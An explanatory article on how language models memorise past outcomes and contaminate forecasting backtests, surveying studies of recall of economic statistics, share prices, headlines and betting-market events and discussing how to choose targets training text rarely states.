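# Memorisation and contamination when language models are tested on dated outcomes, and how to choose targets they are unlikely to have read

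## How a past outcome reaches a model that is asked to predict it

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and uses them to answer questions and write new text. This training text contains nothing, or almost nothing, from after a certain date, called the model's training cutoff. Economists, investors and AI researchers want to know how well these models forecast, and the quickest way to find out is to ask about events that have already happened. But the training text may describe how those events turned out. Contamination is the presence in the training data of test items, their answers, or text that gives the answers away. Temporal leakage, which economists call lookahead bias, occurs when information from after the date of the supposed forecast reaches the prediction.

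### Three dates on one line

On 2 February 2023 the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 4 per cent and said that Britain was still heading for a recession, though a milder one than it had expected in November. According to Kitco's *Bank of England raises borrowing costs to 4%, hints rates near peak* (2023), the Bank expected the recession to last five quarters and output to shrink by 0.5 per cent in 2023.

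Suppose an evaluator tells a model with a training cutoff in August 2025 that today is 2 February 2023, and asks for the probability that Britain will enter a recession that year, in the "technical" sense of two or more successive quarters of falling output. Britain did enter one. Gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) fell by 0.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 and by 0.3 per cent in the fourth, according to the first estimate from Britain's statistics office, the ONS. The ONS published the fourth-quarter figure on the morning of 15 February 2024, and *A UK technical recession confirmed* (Stead, 2024) reported it that day.

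The case has an as-of date, the past date at which the model must imagine itself standing and after which no information may enter the forecast. It has a resolution date, on which the outcome became known. With the training cutoff, they fall in this order:

*as-of date, 2 February 2023 → resolution date, 15 February 2024 → training cutoff, August 2025*

The cutoff falls eighteen months after the resolution date, and people wrote about the recession throughout that time. The model may therefore have memorised the outcome, meaning that training stored it in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a way that lets the model reproduce or use it later. Whether this could have happened depends on the date of the cutoff.

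| Order of the dates | Example cutoff | Can the model recall the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| as-of, resolution, cutoff | August 2025 | Yes |
| as-of, cutoff, resolution | October 2023 | No, but its training text includes months of news that nobody had in February 2023 |
| cutoff, as-of, resolution | December 2022 | No, and its training text includes nothing from after the as-of date |

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) call a question "leakage-eligible" if it resolves before the model's cutoff and clean if it resolves after. The October 2023 model's question is clean by that rule. A stricter evaluator could still object that the forecast is effectively made in October rather than February, because much of the year's economic news had come out by October. A cutoff before the as-of date removes this objection, and some researchers choose their models to meet that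 condition. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for instance, the questions date from 26 October and 9 November 2025, and every model has an earlier cutoff.

Everything above concerns outcomes stored in the model's parameters. A model with a search engine can also look the outcome up, whatever its training cutoff.

### Why evaluators test on the past

A backtest asks a model to predict events whose outcomes the evaluator already knows. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this is second best to recording predictions about the real future and waiting for the outcomes. But waiting can take months or years, which is too long for a developer who wants to compare this month's model with last month's.

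Testing on past outcomes spares researchers a long wait when new data arrive slowly. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested forecasts of American GDP growth over 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. Collecting the same evidence live would take more than twelve years, longer than any model stays in use. For yes-or-no events, past outcomes are useful because there are so many of them. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) started from 3,427 betting markets on the site Polymarket that had already resolved to yes or no. Each market also had a record of its past prices, so the researchers could compare the model's forecast with what traders believed on the same day.

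An evaluator running a backtest wants the probability the model would have given at the as-of date, with only the information available then, but gets the probability the model gives now. Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference with the 2022 football World Cup. A current model names Argentina as champion with near-certainty because it was trained on reports written after the tournament. They also point out that the problem recurs with each new model. Later cutoffs bring events that were still in the future for last year's models into this year's training data, so a test set that was sound on publication becomes unsound for newer models.

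One way to avoid leakage is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), this method is appealing because the evaluator can grade the forecasts immediately, while the outcomes are too recent for the model to recall. Even without leakage, a backtest might be a poor guide to live performance. *FinForesight* (2026), a financial forecasting benchmark, treats it as an open question whether controlled backtests reliably reflect performance on live financial tasks.

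### Three routes into the training text

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by what the leaked text is about. Three of its types explain how a past outcome gets into training data.

In *direct* contamination, the training data contains the test item itself, with its answer. A page from a forecasting site that includes the recession question and the word "yes" would be enough. A translation or paraphrase of it would also count, because Angulo and colleagues classify a case as direct if keeping the item private would have prevented the exposure. Filters that look for copied wording miss paraphrases. In one experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on rephrased test items raised the scores of a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to those of GPT-4.

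*Derivative* contamination occurs when a test item is private but its source is in the training text. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a secret test in clinical genomics with questions based on published case reports. The reports are on the web, so a model can match each question to its report without any of the intended reasoning, even though the test is secret. For a recession question written in February 2023, the source might be the Bank of England's forecast, which supplies background but not the outcome. The problem is worse for many backtest questions because their source contains the answer. Paleka and colleagues describe datasets whose makers generated the questions from news reports after the event.

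*Temporal* contamination occurs when the training text describes what happened after the date a question is set in. The text need not contain the test item or its source. Suppose a test asks which gene causes a disease, given the evidence available in some past year. If the training data include the eventual discovery, the model can retrieve it, even if the question is new.

Searches for copied test items miss this last route because they usually check only whether runs of consecutive words from the item occur in the training corpus. The question "Will Britain enter a recession in 2023?" shares almost no words with this sentence from a later ONS commentary: "The UK economy saw its second successive quarter of negative growth". But anyone who knows the definition of a technical recession can infer the answer from that sentence. Searching for the outcome instead of the question would not help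 much, because one would have to list every sentence that implies a recession, even a line in a retailer's annual report that blames a recession for poor sales.

According to Zhang and Stadie, the state of the world after the as-of date both settles the outcome and generates "bridge data", their term for the text people write between the as-of date and the training cutoff. Because the outcome and the bridge data share a cause, a model trained on the bridge data picks up information about the outcome, even without any copying. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives an example from the stock market. Training data often contain both the original report of a company's loan announcement and later articles on how the market reacted, so a model learns the announcement together with the sharp rise in the share price. When the model is then given the announcement and asked for a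 prediction, it reproduces the rise as if it were the result of analysis.

An outcome can also leak more subtly, through the choice of documents, as Sarkar and Vafa (2024) point out in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. If every document in a training corpus predates the as-of date, but whoever built the corpus kept only news about firms that survived for years afterwards, the selection itself reveals which firms survived, even though no sentence describes the future.

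### Why a clean input is not enough

Economists usually guard against lookahead bias by checking a forecast's inputs. If a third-quarter forecast uses fourth-quarter data by mistake, removing that data fixes the problem. Checking the inputs is not enough with a language model, because the model itself may have learned the later information in training.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, take a 2007 newspaper article on housing and ask for its tone. A model with training text only up to 2007 might well label it optimistic, while one whose training text covers the financial crisis might label it negative, even though the article contains nothing from 2008. Neither label is exactly a misreading, but a reader in 2007 could have chosen only the optimistic one.

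They turn this into a definition. Let *Q* be a task posed as of time *t*, built only from information available at *t*. Let *θ* stand for the model's actual parameters, and *θₜ* for the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from information up to *t* alone. Write *A*(*Q*, *θ*) for the answer that parameters *θ* give. The task is future-invariant if

*A*(*Q*, *θₜ*) = *A*(*Q*, *θ*),

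and it suffers from lookahead bias if the two answers differ. Since the model with parameters *θₜ* usually doesn't exist, Lopez-Lira and colleagues offer a question to use in its place: would an analyst's answer differ if the analyst knew what happened after *t*? If the reply is yes, or even plausibly yes, the later training text can affect the result.

Extracting names, dates and reported figures from a document generally passes, as do counting words and identifying the language. Judging sentiment, picking out what is "important", generating expectations, and deciding which documents resemble each other in some economically meaningful way all fail. Tasks that only look like extraction are the easiest to misjudge. For example, "List the risks in this 2007 earnings call" requires deciding which remarks count as risks, and that depends on which worries came true.

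Sarkar and Vafa found a model doing this. They gave it earnings calls (the conference calls in which executives present results to investors) from September to November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8 per cent of the outputs. In the example they print, from a call by the video company Zoom on 5 September 2019, the output names the pandemic and also warns of competition "as more companies shift to remote work". That warning would have seemed ordinary in 2019, so a search for anachronisms would not catch it.

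The effect also appears in outputs other than written text. In *DatedGPT* (2026), models with later training data predicted stock returns better than versions whose training had stopped before the year in question. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026) tested encoders, models that only turn passages into lists of numbers, which a search system uses to find relevant passages. An encoder trained further on later calls found the right answers in earlier calls more often than the encoder available at the time. Extra training on old calls gave no such gain, so the later text was responsible. But the advantage disappeared when every encoder was trained from scratch on the same amount of text, and Brini found no advantage for return forecasts.

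So a task can be open to leakage without the leak having much effect on the predictions. Arunkumar and colleagues had models read statements by the American central bank. Most of the modern models could recall which past years had strong growth, yet their readings produced no detectable improvement in GDP forecasts. That is weak reassurance, since the test could reliably detect only a change in forecast error of roughly 9 per cent or more. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared current models with a rater built on GPT-2, whose original training text ends in 2017. All of them judged the same news summaries about healthcare firms. The current models' ratings were hardly better at ranking returns one and three months ahead. If hindsight had caused the small difference, it should have shrunk after the current models' training cutoffs,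 but it did not. The twelve-month comparison was inconclusive, because two raters that both predated the outcomes also diverged. A current model had written the summaries, so even the GPT-2 rater's input was not entirely free of hindsight.

### What a backtest score is made of

Forecasting tests commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *P* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

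Brier score = (*P* − *Y*)².

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One who gave the British recession a probability of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and one who said 0.95 scores 0.0025. If the evidence supports only 0.6, however, forecasting 0.6 gives an average score of 0.24, while forecasting 0.95 gives about 0.36, because the event fails to happen four times in ten and the score is then 0.9025. Extreme forecasts therefore improve the expected score only when the forecaster has strong evidence for them, as one who has already read the outcome does.

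Zhang and Stadie attribute a backtest score to three components. Skill is the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on questions close to its training cutoff, where its background knowledge is freshest. Leakage is memorised information about the outcome.

In an invented example, three versions of one model reason equally well, and each is asked about the British recession as of February 2023. The version with a cutoff in December 2020 has no text on the inflation and rate rises of 2022. It gives a probability of 0.4 and scores 0.36. The version with a cutoff in December 2022 has that text, gives 0.6 and scores 0.16. This improvement of 0.20 is due to recency and is legitimate. The version with a cutoff in August 2025 gives 0.95 and scores 0.0025. If it would have given 0.6 without the later reports, the further improvement of almost 0.16 is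 due to leakage.

An evaluator rarely has all three versions. With only the newest, the evaluator sees a score of 0.0025 and must guess how much of it came from forecasting rather than from having read the answer. Averaging over many questions does not solve this by itself, because the recency of the model's background knowledge and the chance of leakage both depend on the training cutoff. If a question resolved a month before the cutoff, the model has plenty of fresh background on it, but the answer may also be in the training text.

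## Which past outcomes models can recall

An outcome that became known before a model's training cutoff may well be in its training text, but the model may not be able to recall it. Recall depends mostly on how often the text states the outcome and how large the model is.

### Repetition and model size

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot count how often it states a given fact, but anyone can search the text used to train OLMo. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 1,197 simple questions in twelve languages, such as what the capital of France is. They then counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer ("France" and "Paris"). Across all the languages, the chance of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm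 of that count (correlation 0.93). Going from 10 documents to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

In English, the cutoff that best separated the facts OLMo knew from those it didn't was 108 documents. Predicting that OLMo knows every fact above this cutoff and none below it was right for 82 per cent of the facts. This is only slightly better than always predicting success, since OLMo answered roughly 80 per cent of the English questions correctly. OLMo also recalled some facts that its Catalan text hardly mentions, mostly because its English text mentions them often, so rarity in one language offers limited protection against recall.

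Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions about rarely mentioned things badly, and Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more of their training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings, among other earlier work, and adds a formula that combines how often something is mentioned with the size of the model.

They asked 16 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automatic checker looked up every reference, and each model got a score between 0 and 1 on each topic for how real and relevant its references were. The best fit was

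quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of publications on the topic, a stand-in for how often training text discusses it. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in the scores. Model size alone accounts for 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds the other 18.

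The shape comes from a theory in which a network stores far more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal. Extra parameters reduce the interference, because two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√*N*. The model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference. Smith and colleagues say their data fit this account but don't prove it.

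The formula has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone who relies on a target being rare. The ratio of the two coefficients is 1.48/0.46, or about 3.2, so a model ten times larger can cope with a topic about 10^3.2, or 1,600, times rarer. Solving for the number of publications at which the score reaches 0.5 gives:

| Model size (parameters) | Publications needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | about 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has |
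| 70 billion | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | about 780 |
| 1.6 trillion | about 9 |

A topic can be too obscure for one generation of models and easy for the next. But the last row goes beyond the model sizes used for the fit, and it probably overstates recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, where the formula predicts 0.56. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their rounded coefficients give a figure nearer 33 trillion. Choosing a rare topic still reduces the chance that a model can recall the outcome, but it helps less as models get larger.

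The factor of 1,600 can't be applied directly to targets such as unemployment figures, because *S* counts publications on a topic, not statements of one fact, and Smith and colleagues did not test numerical quantities. Their study is also observational, and larger models tend to be newer and have better training data, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Experiments that insert a known number of copies of a text into the training data give clearer evidence of cause.

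The general trend is easier to trust because it also appears within the topics. Among the real papers that each Llama model recalled, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the larger model was recalling less-cited papers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sorts factual questions by the size at which models begin to answer them reliably. Naming the capital of Norway takes less than half a billion parameters, and giving the year of the Battle of Hastings takes between 7 and 32 billion. Giving a date from the history of Eliot, a town in York County, takes between 235 billion and a trillion.

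### Economic statistics

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, recalls economic data. In the basic version, they gave the model only a variable and a date, as in "What was the level of the S&P 500 on May 2nd, 2020?", and asked for a precise answer and a confidence level. The model has no evidence to reason from, so a long run of accurate answers has to come from memory. For series that statisticians revise after publication, the researchers asked for the earliest estimate.

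The table gives the average size of GPT-4o's errors, with the number of observations in brackets. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reported the most recent pre-cutoff years separately for only the last two series.

| Series | Jan 1990 – Sep 2023 | Oct 2014 – Sep 2023 | Oct 2023 – Feb 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points (405) | – | 0.26 points (17) |
| Inflation | 0.04 points (405) | – | 0.38 points (17) |
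| GDP growth | 0.15 points (134) | – | 0.95 points (6) |
| Housing starts | 3.9% (399) | 1.1% (106) | 8.5% (17) |
| Monthly change in payrolls | 66.3% (405) | 0.0% (108) | 97.4% (17) |

GPT-4o's unemployment figures for the 405 months before its cutoff were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, which leaves little doubt that it had memorised them. Its error after the cutoff was still only 0.26 points, but unemployment moves slowly, so any guess near the last known figure will be close. A harder test is whether the answer falls on the correct side of 4 per cent. GPT-4o's answers were on the correct side for 99 per cent of the months before the cutoff and for 9 of the 17 months after it.

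GPT-4o's score of 9 out of only 17 months is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 77 per cent. That range excludes anything close to the earlier 99 per cent, so the drop is real, but it is too wide to show whether GPT-4o forecasts unemployment well, badly or no better than chance. The six quarters of GDP growth are even weaker evidence, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat the post-cutoff figures as descriptive.

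GPT-4o recalled recent payroll figures much more accurately than older ones. For the nine years before the cutoff, it gave the monthly change in American employment with an average error that rounds to zero. The 66 per cent average error for the whole period therefore comes from earlier months, whose errors must average about 90 per cent. These percentages make the older recall look worse than it was, because a percentage error becomes very large when the true change is close to zero. Over the whole period, GPT-4o still got the direction of the change right 94 per cent of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute the better recent recall to denser coverage of recent years in the training text.

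How well a model recalls past figures also depends on the series. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on quarterly US economic data going back to the 1940s. It recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately over the whole period. For GDP growth and industrial production, it followed the recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its GDP answers had a correlation of about 0.79 with the actual figures.

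GPT-4o seems to have done much better on GDP. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference, but the target may also have mattered. They asked for one quarter's annualised growth, which is very volatile. In at least one test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for growth over a full year, which is smoother.

Crane and colleagues also found that the models' wrong answers for GDP growth blended the first estimate with later revisions, regardless of which the prompt asked for. Text about a quarter's growth may quote either number, often without making clear which. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that values from later quarters pulled the answers towards them. Mixing values in these ways has little effect on unemployment, which changes little from one quarter to the next, but it badly distorts a volatile series like GDP growth. That may be why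 models recall the two so differently.

Even imprecise recall can contaminate a test. A model that remembers only that the American economy shrank badly in early 2009 cannot give the growth rate to a decimal place, but it can answer a yes-or-no question about whether there was a recession.

### Headlines and share prices

Models can also recall when news appeared, which matters because researchers often ask them to forecast from old articles. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine a day, and asked for the date. The 90,123 headlines ran from January 1990 to February 2025. For days before its cutoff, GPT-4o named the right year 98 per cent of the time, the right month 90 per cent and the exact day 47 per cent. For days after the cutoff, these figures fell to 29, 21 and 8 per cent, and the average error grew from under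 ten days to more than a year.

The 8 per cent of exactly correct answers in the later results is far more than random guessing among the days of those 17 months would produce, though Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe these results as essentially random guessing. Some front pages make their date obvious, such as those from the morning after a presidential election. A little text from after the stated cutoff may also have reached the training data.

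The researchers also asked for month-end closing share prices. They divided American companies into five groups by market value and drew 50 from each group every year. The table again shows average errors, with the number of observations in brackets, and adds how often GPT-4o's answers moved in the right direction from one month to the next.

| Company size | Error, Jan 1990 – Sep 2023 | Error, Jan 2014 – Sep 2023 | Right direction, Jan 2014 – Sep 2023 | Error, Oct 2023 – Dec 2024 |
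|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 24.7% (11,925) | 15.2% (5,415) | 49% | 97.8% (238) |
| Second | 19.2% (12,262) | 10.2% (5,448) | 59% | 46.1% (302) |
| Third | 17.1% (13,077) | 6.5% (5,403) | 64% | 39.2% (290) |
| Fourth | 14.2% (13,593) | 4.8% (5,309) | 69% | 23.5% (322) |
| Largest | 11.3% (14,816) | 3.2% (5,444) | 80% | 27.3% (390) |

Recall improves steadily with company size, presumably because people write more about large companies, and it is much better for the last decade than for the whole period. The direction column is the relevant one for a test of stock-picking. For the smallest companies, GPT-4o could give roughly the right share price but did no better than chance at saying whether it had risen or fallen that month. For the largest, it got the direction right four times in five. The post-cutoff errors should be read with some caution because GPT-4o declined to answer more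 than half of those questions.

Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025), in *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, used a similar method, asking models for past stock returns without any context. They found negligible bias in smaller models and in finer-grained data. The finding on finer-grained data is consistent with the table's results for the smallest companies. The finding on smaller models may not help evaluators for long, since they mostly want to test the newest and largest models.

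Prominence does not always lead to good recall, however. Lopez-Lira and colleagues separately tested the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies, among the most written-about firms in the world. GPT-4o's average error before the cutoff was 0.4 per cent for Meta (over 137 months), 1.8 per cent for Alphabet, Google's parent company (229 months), 8 per cent for Amazon and 10 per cent for Tesla. But it was 24 per cent for Nvidia (293 months), 27 per cent for Microsoft (401 months) and 36 per cent for Apple (399 months). GPT-4o recalled Apple's share price less accurately than that of a typical company in the smallest group.

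Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that these shares have such long histories that the older prices may be diluted in the training text. Stock splits may be a better explanation. When a company splits its shares, data providers usually adjust all the earlier prices downwards, so two different prices circulate for the same day. If a model gives the adjusted price and the evaluator uses the original one, the model's answer will be far too low. GPT-4o's errors on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were mostly too low. Apple split its shares four times between 1990 and 2023, while Meta, whose prices were recalled best, never did. For dates after the cutoff, GPT-4o's answers for Nvidia, which split its shares ten for one in June 2024, were instead too high, at more than five times the true price on average.

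The results for these companies also show that comparing the size of errors before and after the cutoff can mislead. GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's price right in 73 per cent of the months before the cutoff but only 30 per cent of the months after it. Yet its errors on Apple and Microsoft were smaller after the cutoff, at 15 and 19 per cent, which alone would suggest that it had memorised nothing. The post-cutoff samples are tiny, at 5 to 12 months for each of the seven companies.

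In another version of the test, the prompt included the two previous month-end prices, and GPT-4o's error on Apple's share price before the cutoff fell from 36 to 6 per cent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt without those prices had understated what GPT-4o could recall. The smaller error alone cannot show that, because a share price seldom moves far in a month, and with the same help the error on Apple was only 4 per cent after the cutoff. The direction of the price change is better evidence, because with the extra prices GPT-4o got it right in 84 per cent of months before the cutoff and in little more than half of the ten or so months after it.

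### Events on betting markets

Forecasting questions cover a wider range of subjects than economic series do. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) took 100 events from the American betting exchange Kalshi. All of the events closed before October 2023, and so before the training cutoff of every model tested. The researchers asked each model whether it recognised each event and, if so, how it turned out.

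The models recalled entertainment outcomes most reliably. They did badly on politics and on climate and weather, where they often recalled a wrong outcome. This is in large part because the questions in those categories were about details that few people write about once the day has passed. A typical weather question asked for the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023. The politics questions tended to be about things like President Biden's approval rating on a particular day, because American regulation kept ordinary election markets off Kalshi at the time.

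*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) found a different ranking, in which elections and economics ranked highest. The paper tested four newer models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on 1,300 Polymarket questions that closed in 2023 or 2024. The election questions included which party would control the House of Representatives after the 2024 vote, an outcome that news organisations across the country reported.

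A subject label such as "politics" is a poor guide to whether a model will recall an outcome. It matters more whether the question concerns a widely reported event or a number that was news for one day. Both kinds occur within the same subject. The Polymarket "climate" category, for example, included a question about a volcanic eruption in Iceland, which people would have discussed for longer than an afternoon's temperature in Miami. The Kalshi sample also has only 100 events across all subjects, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one of them.

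Even correct recall can be imprecise. Yang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash which song was number one on the American singles chart on 13 July 2023. It correctly named Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire", but it had recalled the chart dated 15 July and treated it as the chart for 13 July. If a different song had been number one on 13 July, the same memory would have produced a confident wrong answer.

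### When the memory is false

Small models still give answers when they cannot recall something. The smallest model in Smith and colleagues' study, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which only 22 could pass the check. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models more often retrieve a real paper and get some of its details wrong.

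Models also differ in how often they falsely claim to remember an event. In the Kalshi test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout claimed to recognise events in every category, but nearly all their recollections about weather and politics were false.

False recall can lead to a worse score than no recall. A model that wrongly recalls that Britain avoided a recession in 2023, and so gives the recession a probability of 0.05, gets a Brier score of 0.9025, whereas a model that recalled nothing and gave a probability of 0.5 would get 0.25.

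Memory helps on average only if a small enough share of it is false. A model that always gives 95 per cent to the outcome it recalls scores 0.0025 when the memory is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong. If a share *f* of its memories is false, its average score is 0.0025 + 0.9*f*. This is better than the 0.25 it would score by always giving 50 per cent, as long as *f* is below about 0.27.

The 2026 models were well below that level. Bhaskara and colleagues gave each recollection 1 if the outcome and the supporting details were right, 0.5 if only the outcome was right, and 0 if the outcome was wrong. The average was about 0.91, excluding cases in which a model recalled no outcome, so at most one recollection in ten can have had the wrong outcome. Memory should raise these models' backtest scores overall, whereas it probably lowers Llama 4 Scout's score on the weather.

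Bhaskara and colleagues then asked whether false memories are also associated with worse predictions on similar questions. For each question, they found the ten past markets with the most similar wording and checked how well the model recalled them. They compared models on the same question to remove differences in question difficulty. Each similar market whose outcome the model recalled wrongly was associated with an increase of about 0.020 in the squared error of the prediction, compared with a market whose outcome it recalled correctly but with some details wrong. Each market on which the model recalled nothing was associated with an increase of only 0.007 over the same baseline. Getting the details right as well brought no detectable benefit.

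Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that reducing false memories would improve forecasting more than adding knowledge would. Their evidence is only an association, and thin coverage of a subject in the training text could cause both the false memories and the poor predictions. The main regressions also use markets that had already closed, so the models may have recalled the events they were asked to forecast. For markets that were still open, the researchers had no outcomes, so they measured each forecast's distance from the market price. Better recall of similar past events was associated with a smaller squared distance, but they found no reliable relationship using a logarithmic measure.

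When Yang and colleagues gave models search results about the past Kalshi events, the answers often got worse on the events the models were worst at recalling. These tended to be questions about a precise figure, such as an approval rating, and the articles contained several similar numbers for different dates. A poor score on such questions therefore does not prove that the test was free of leakage, since the model may have been drawing on later text and getting it wrong.

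## Defining targets that training text rarely states

Models recall best what people have often written down, so an evaluator can reduce leakage by asking about outcomes that are rarely written about. The target is the exact quantity or event that a model must predict, including how the evaluator computes and scores it. British GDP growth in 2023 is a poor target for a backtest because many articles give the number. Whether hotel bookings grew faster in Leeds than in Sheffield in March 2023 is probably a safer target, but it may also be harder to predict, harder to score and less worth knowing.

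### Five requirements that conflict

A good backtest target meets five requirements:

- Training text seldom states the outcome.
- Nobody could work the outcome out from other facts that the text does state.
- The outcome has no strong tie to a famous event.
- Evidence from before the as-of date helps to predict it.
- Any two people scoring the same forecast would agree.

A model trained on text about a famous event can infer outcomes that nobody has written down. Few articles give the number of job adverts for hotel staff in April 2020, but anyone who remembers the pandemic knows that the number fell sharply.

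The requirements conflict. An outcome usually needs an official record to be scored without dispute, and published records end up in training data. Events with plenty of evidence in advance, such as elections, are also widely reported afterwards. People write less beforehand about the causes of more obscure outcomes, so a model has little to reason from.

Rarity also has to go a long way before it helps much. Let *b* be the Brier score a model would get from legitimate information alone, and let *w*, between 0 and 1, be how far memory pulls its forecast towards the true outcome. If memory never misleads, leakage improves the score, as Zhang and Stadie show, by

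*b* × *w*(2 − *w*).

A model that would give the British recession a probability of 0.6 without any memory of the outcome has *b* = 0.16. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to certainty, it says 0.8 and scores 0.04, which is three-quarters of the gain from knowing the answer. A target that reduces full recall to this halfway pull therefore removes only a quarter of the inflation. Leakage has little effect on very obscure questions, where *w* is near zero, or on easy ones, where *b* is near zero because the model would have been right anyway, but easy questions test very little.

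### Answers stored in tables

A language model may have read Bitcoin's closing price on an ordinary Monday, even though people rarely write a sentence about it, because training data include spreadsheets and data files as well as prose.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a language model further trained on T4, a corpus of about 4 million tables. In one test task, the model is given a date and Bitcoin's opening, high, low and adjusted closing prices for that day, and must choose which of four price ranges contains the closing price. Tabula-8B was right 99.1 per cent of the time. When Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for individual test days, they found three copies of the record for 27 May 2019 and four of the record for 20 April 2021, all of which included the exact closing price.

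The task was also flawed because the input contained the answer. An adjusted closing price differs from the ordinary one only because of dividends and share splits, and Bitcoin has neither. Nobody can tell from the 99.1 per cent how much came from memory and how much from copying the input.

Gorla and Puduppully trained a second model from Tabula-8B's base model on general instructions and examples of the four-range format, but not on T4. On 12 financial datasets, Tabula-8B beat always naming the most common range by 66 percentage points, and the second model beat it by 48. On 14 other datasets, both models beat it by only about 7 points. The 48 points probably come largely from inputs that reveal the answer, while the extra 18 are consistent with memorised prices.

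An answer can also follow from facts in unrelated text. In another task, the model was given the date of a workout on a Peloton exercise bike and had to name the day of the week. It was right 99.4 per cent of the time. The researchers found no Peloton records in T4, so a search for copies of the test items would not have detected a problem. But 844 records in other tables, including one of transit delays in Toronto, paired 30 November 2021 with "Tuesday".

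### Asking about a stock index in five ways

A natural response is to ask for a figure calculated from well-known numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o about three American stock indices (the S&P 500, the Dow Jones and the Nasdaq Composite) in several forms. The table gives results for the S&P 500, except in the last row, which covers all three pairings of the indices.

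| Target | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff | Right direction (or index) before | Right direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily level | 0.61% | 16.87% | 81% | 46% |
| Daily level, given the two previous days' levels | 0.50% | 0.64% | 81% | 54% |
| Monthly return | 3.36 points | 3.20 points | 85% | 42% |
| Whether the index rose or fell that month | – | – | 83% | – |
| Which of two indices did better that month | – | – | 83–87% | – |

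The daily results cover 8,488 days before the cutoff and roughly 300 after it. The monthly returns cover 405 months before the cutoff and only 12 after it.

Without any help, GPT-4o's error was far larger after the cutoff than before it, which is consistent with the earlier answers coming from memory. When the prompt included the two previous days' levels, the average error was almost the same before the cutoff (0.50 per cent) and after it (0.64 per cent). These similar errors don't rule out leakage, because repeating yesterday's level would also give a small error. The direction of the move is more revealing, as it was for Apple's share price. GPT-4o got the direction right on 81 per cent of days before the cutoff and 54 per cent after, and the later figure is consistent with guessing.

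The monthly returns have the same problem. GPT-4o's average error was slightly smaller after the cutoff, but it named the direction correctly in only 5 months out of 12, down from 85 per cent before. Defining a target therefore includes choosing how to score it, because a poor scoring rule can hide leakage completely.

A model may be able to recall a target even when the target has to be calculated from other figures. People write less about which stock index did better in a given month than about the indices themselves, but GPT-4o named the better performer in 87 per cent of months for the S&P 500 and the Dow, 83 per cent for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, and 84 per cent for the Nasdaq and the Dow. The question included no evidence about the month, and guessing would be right about half the time.

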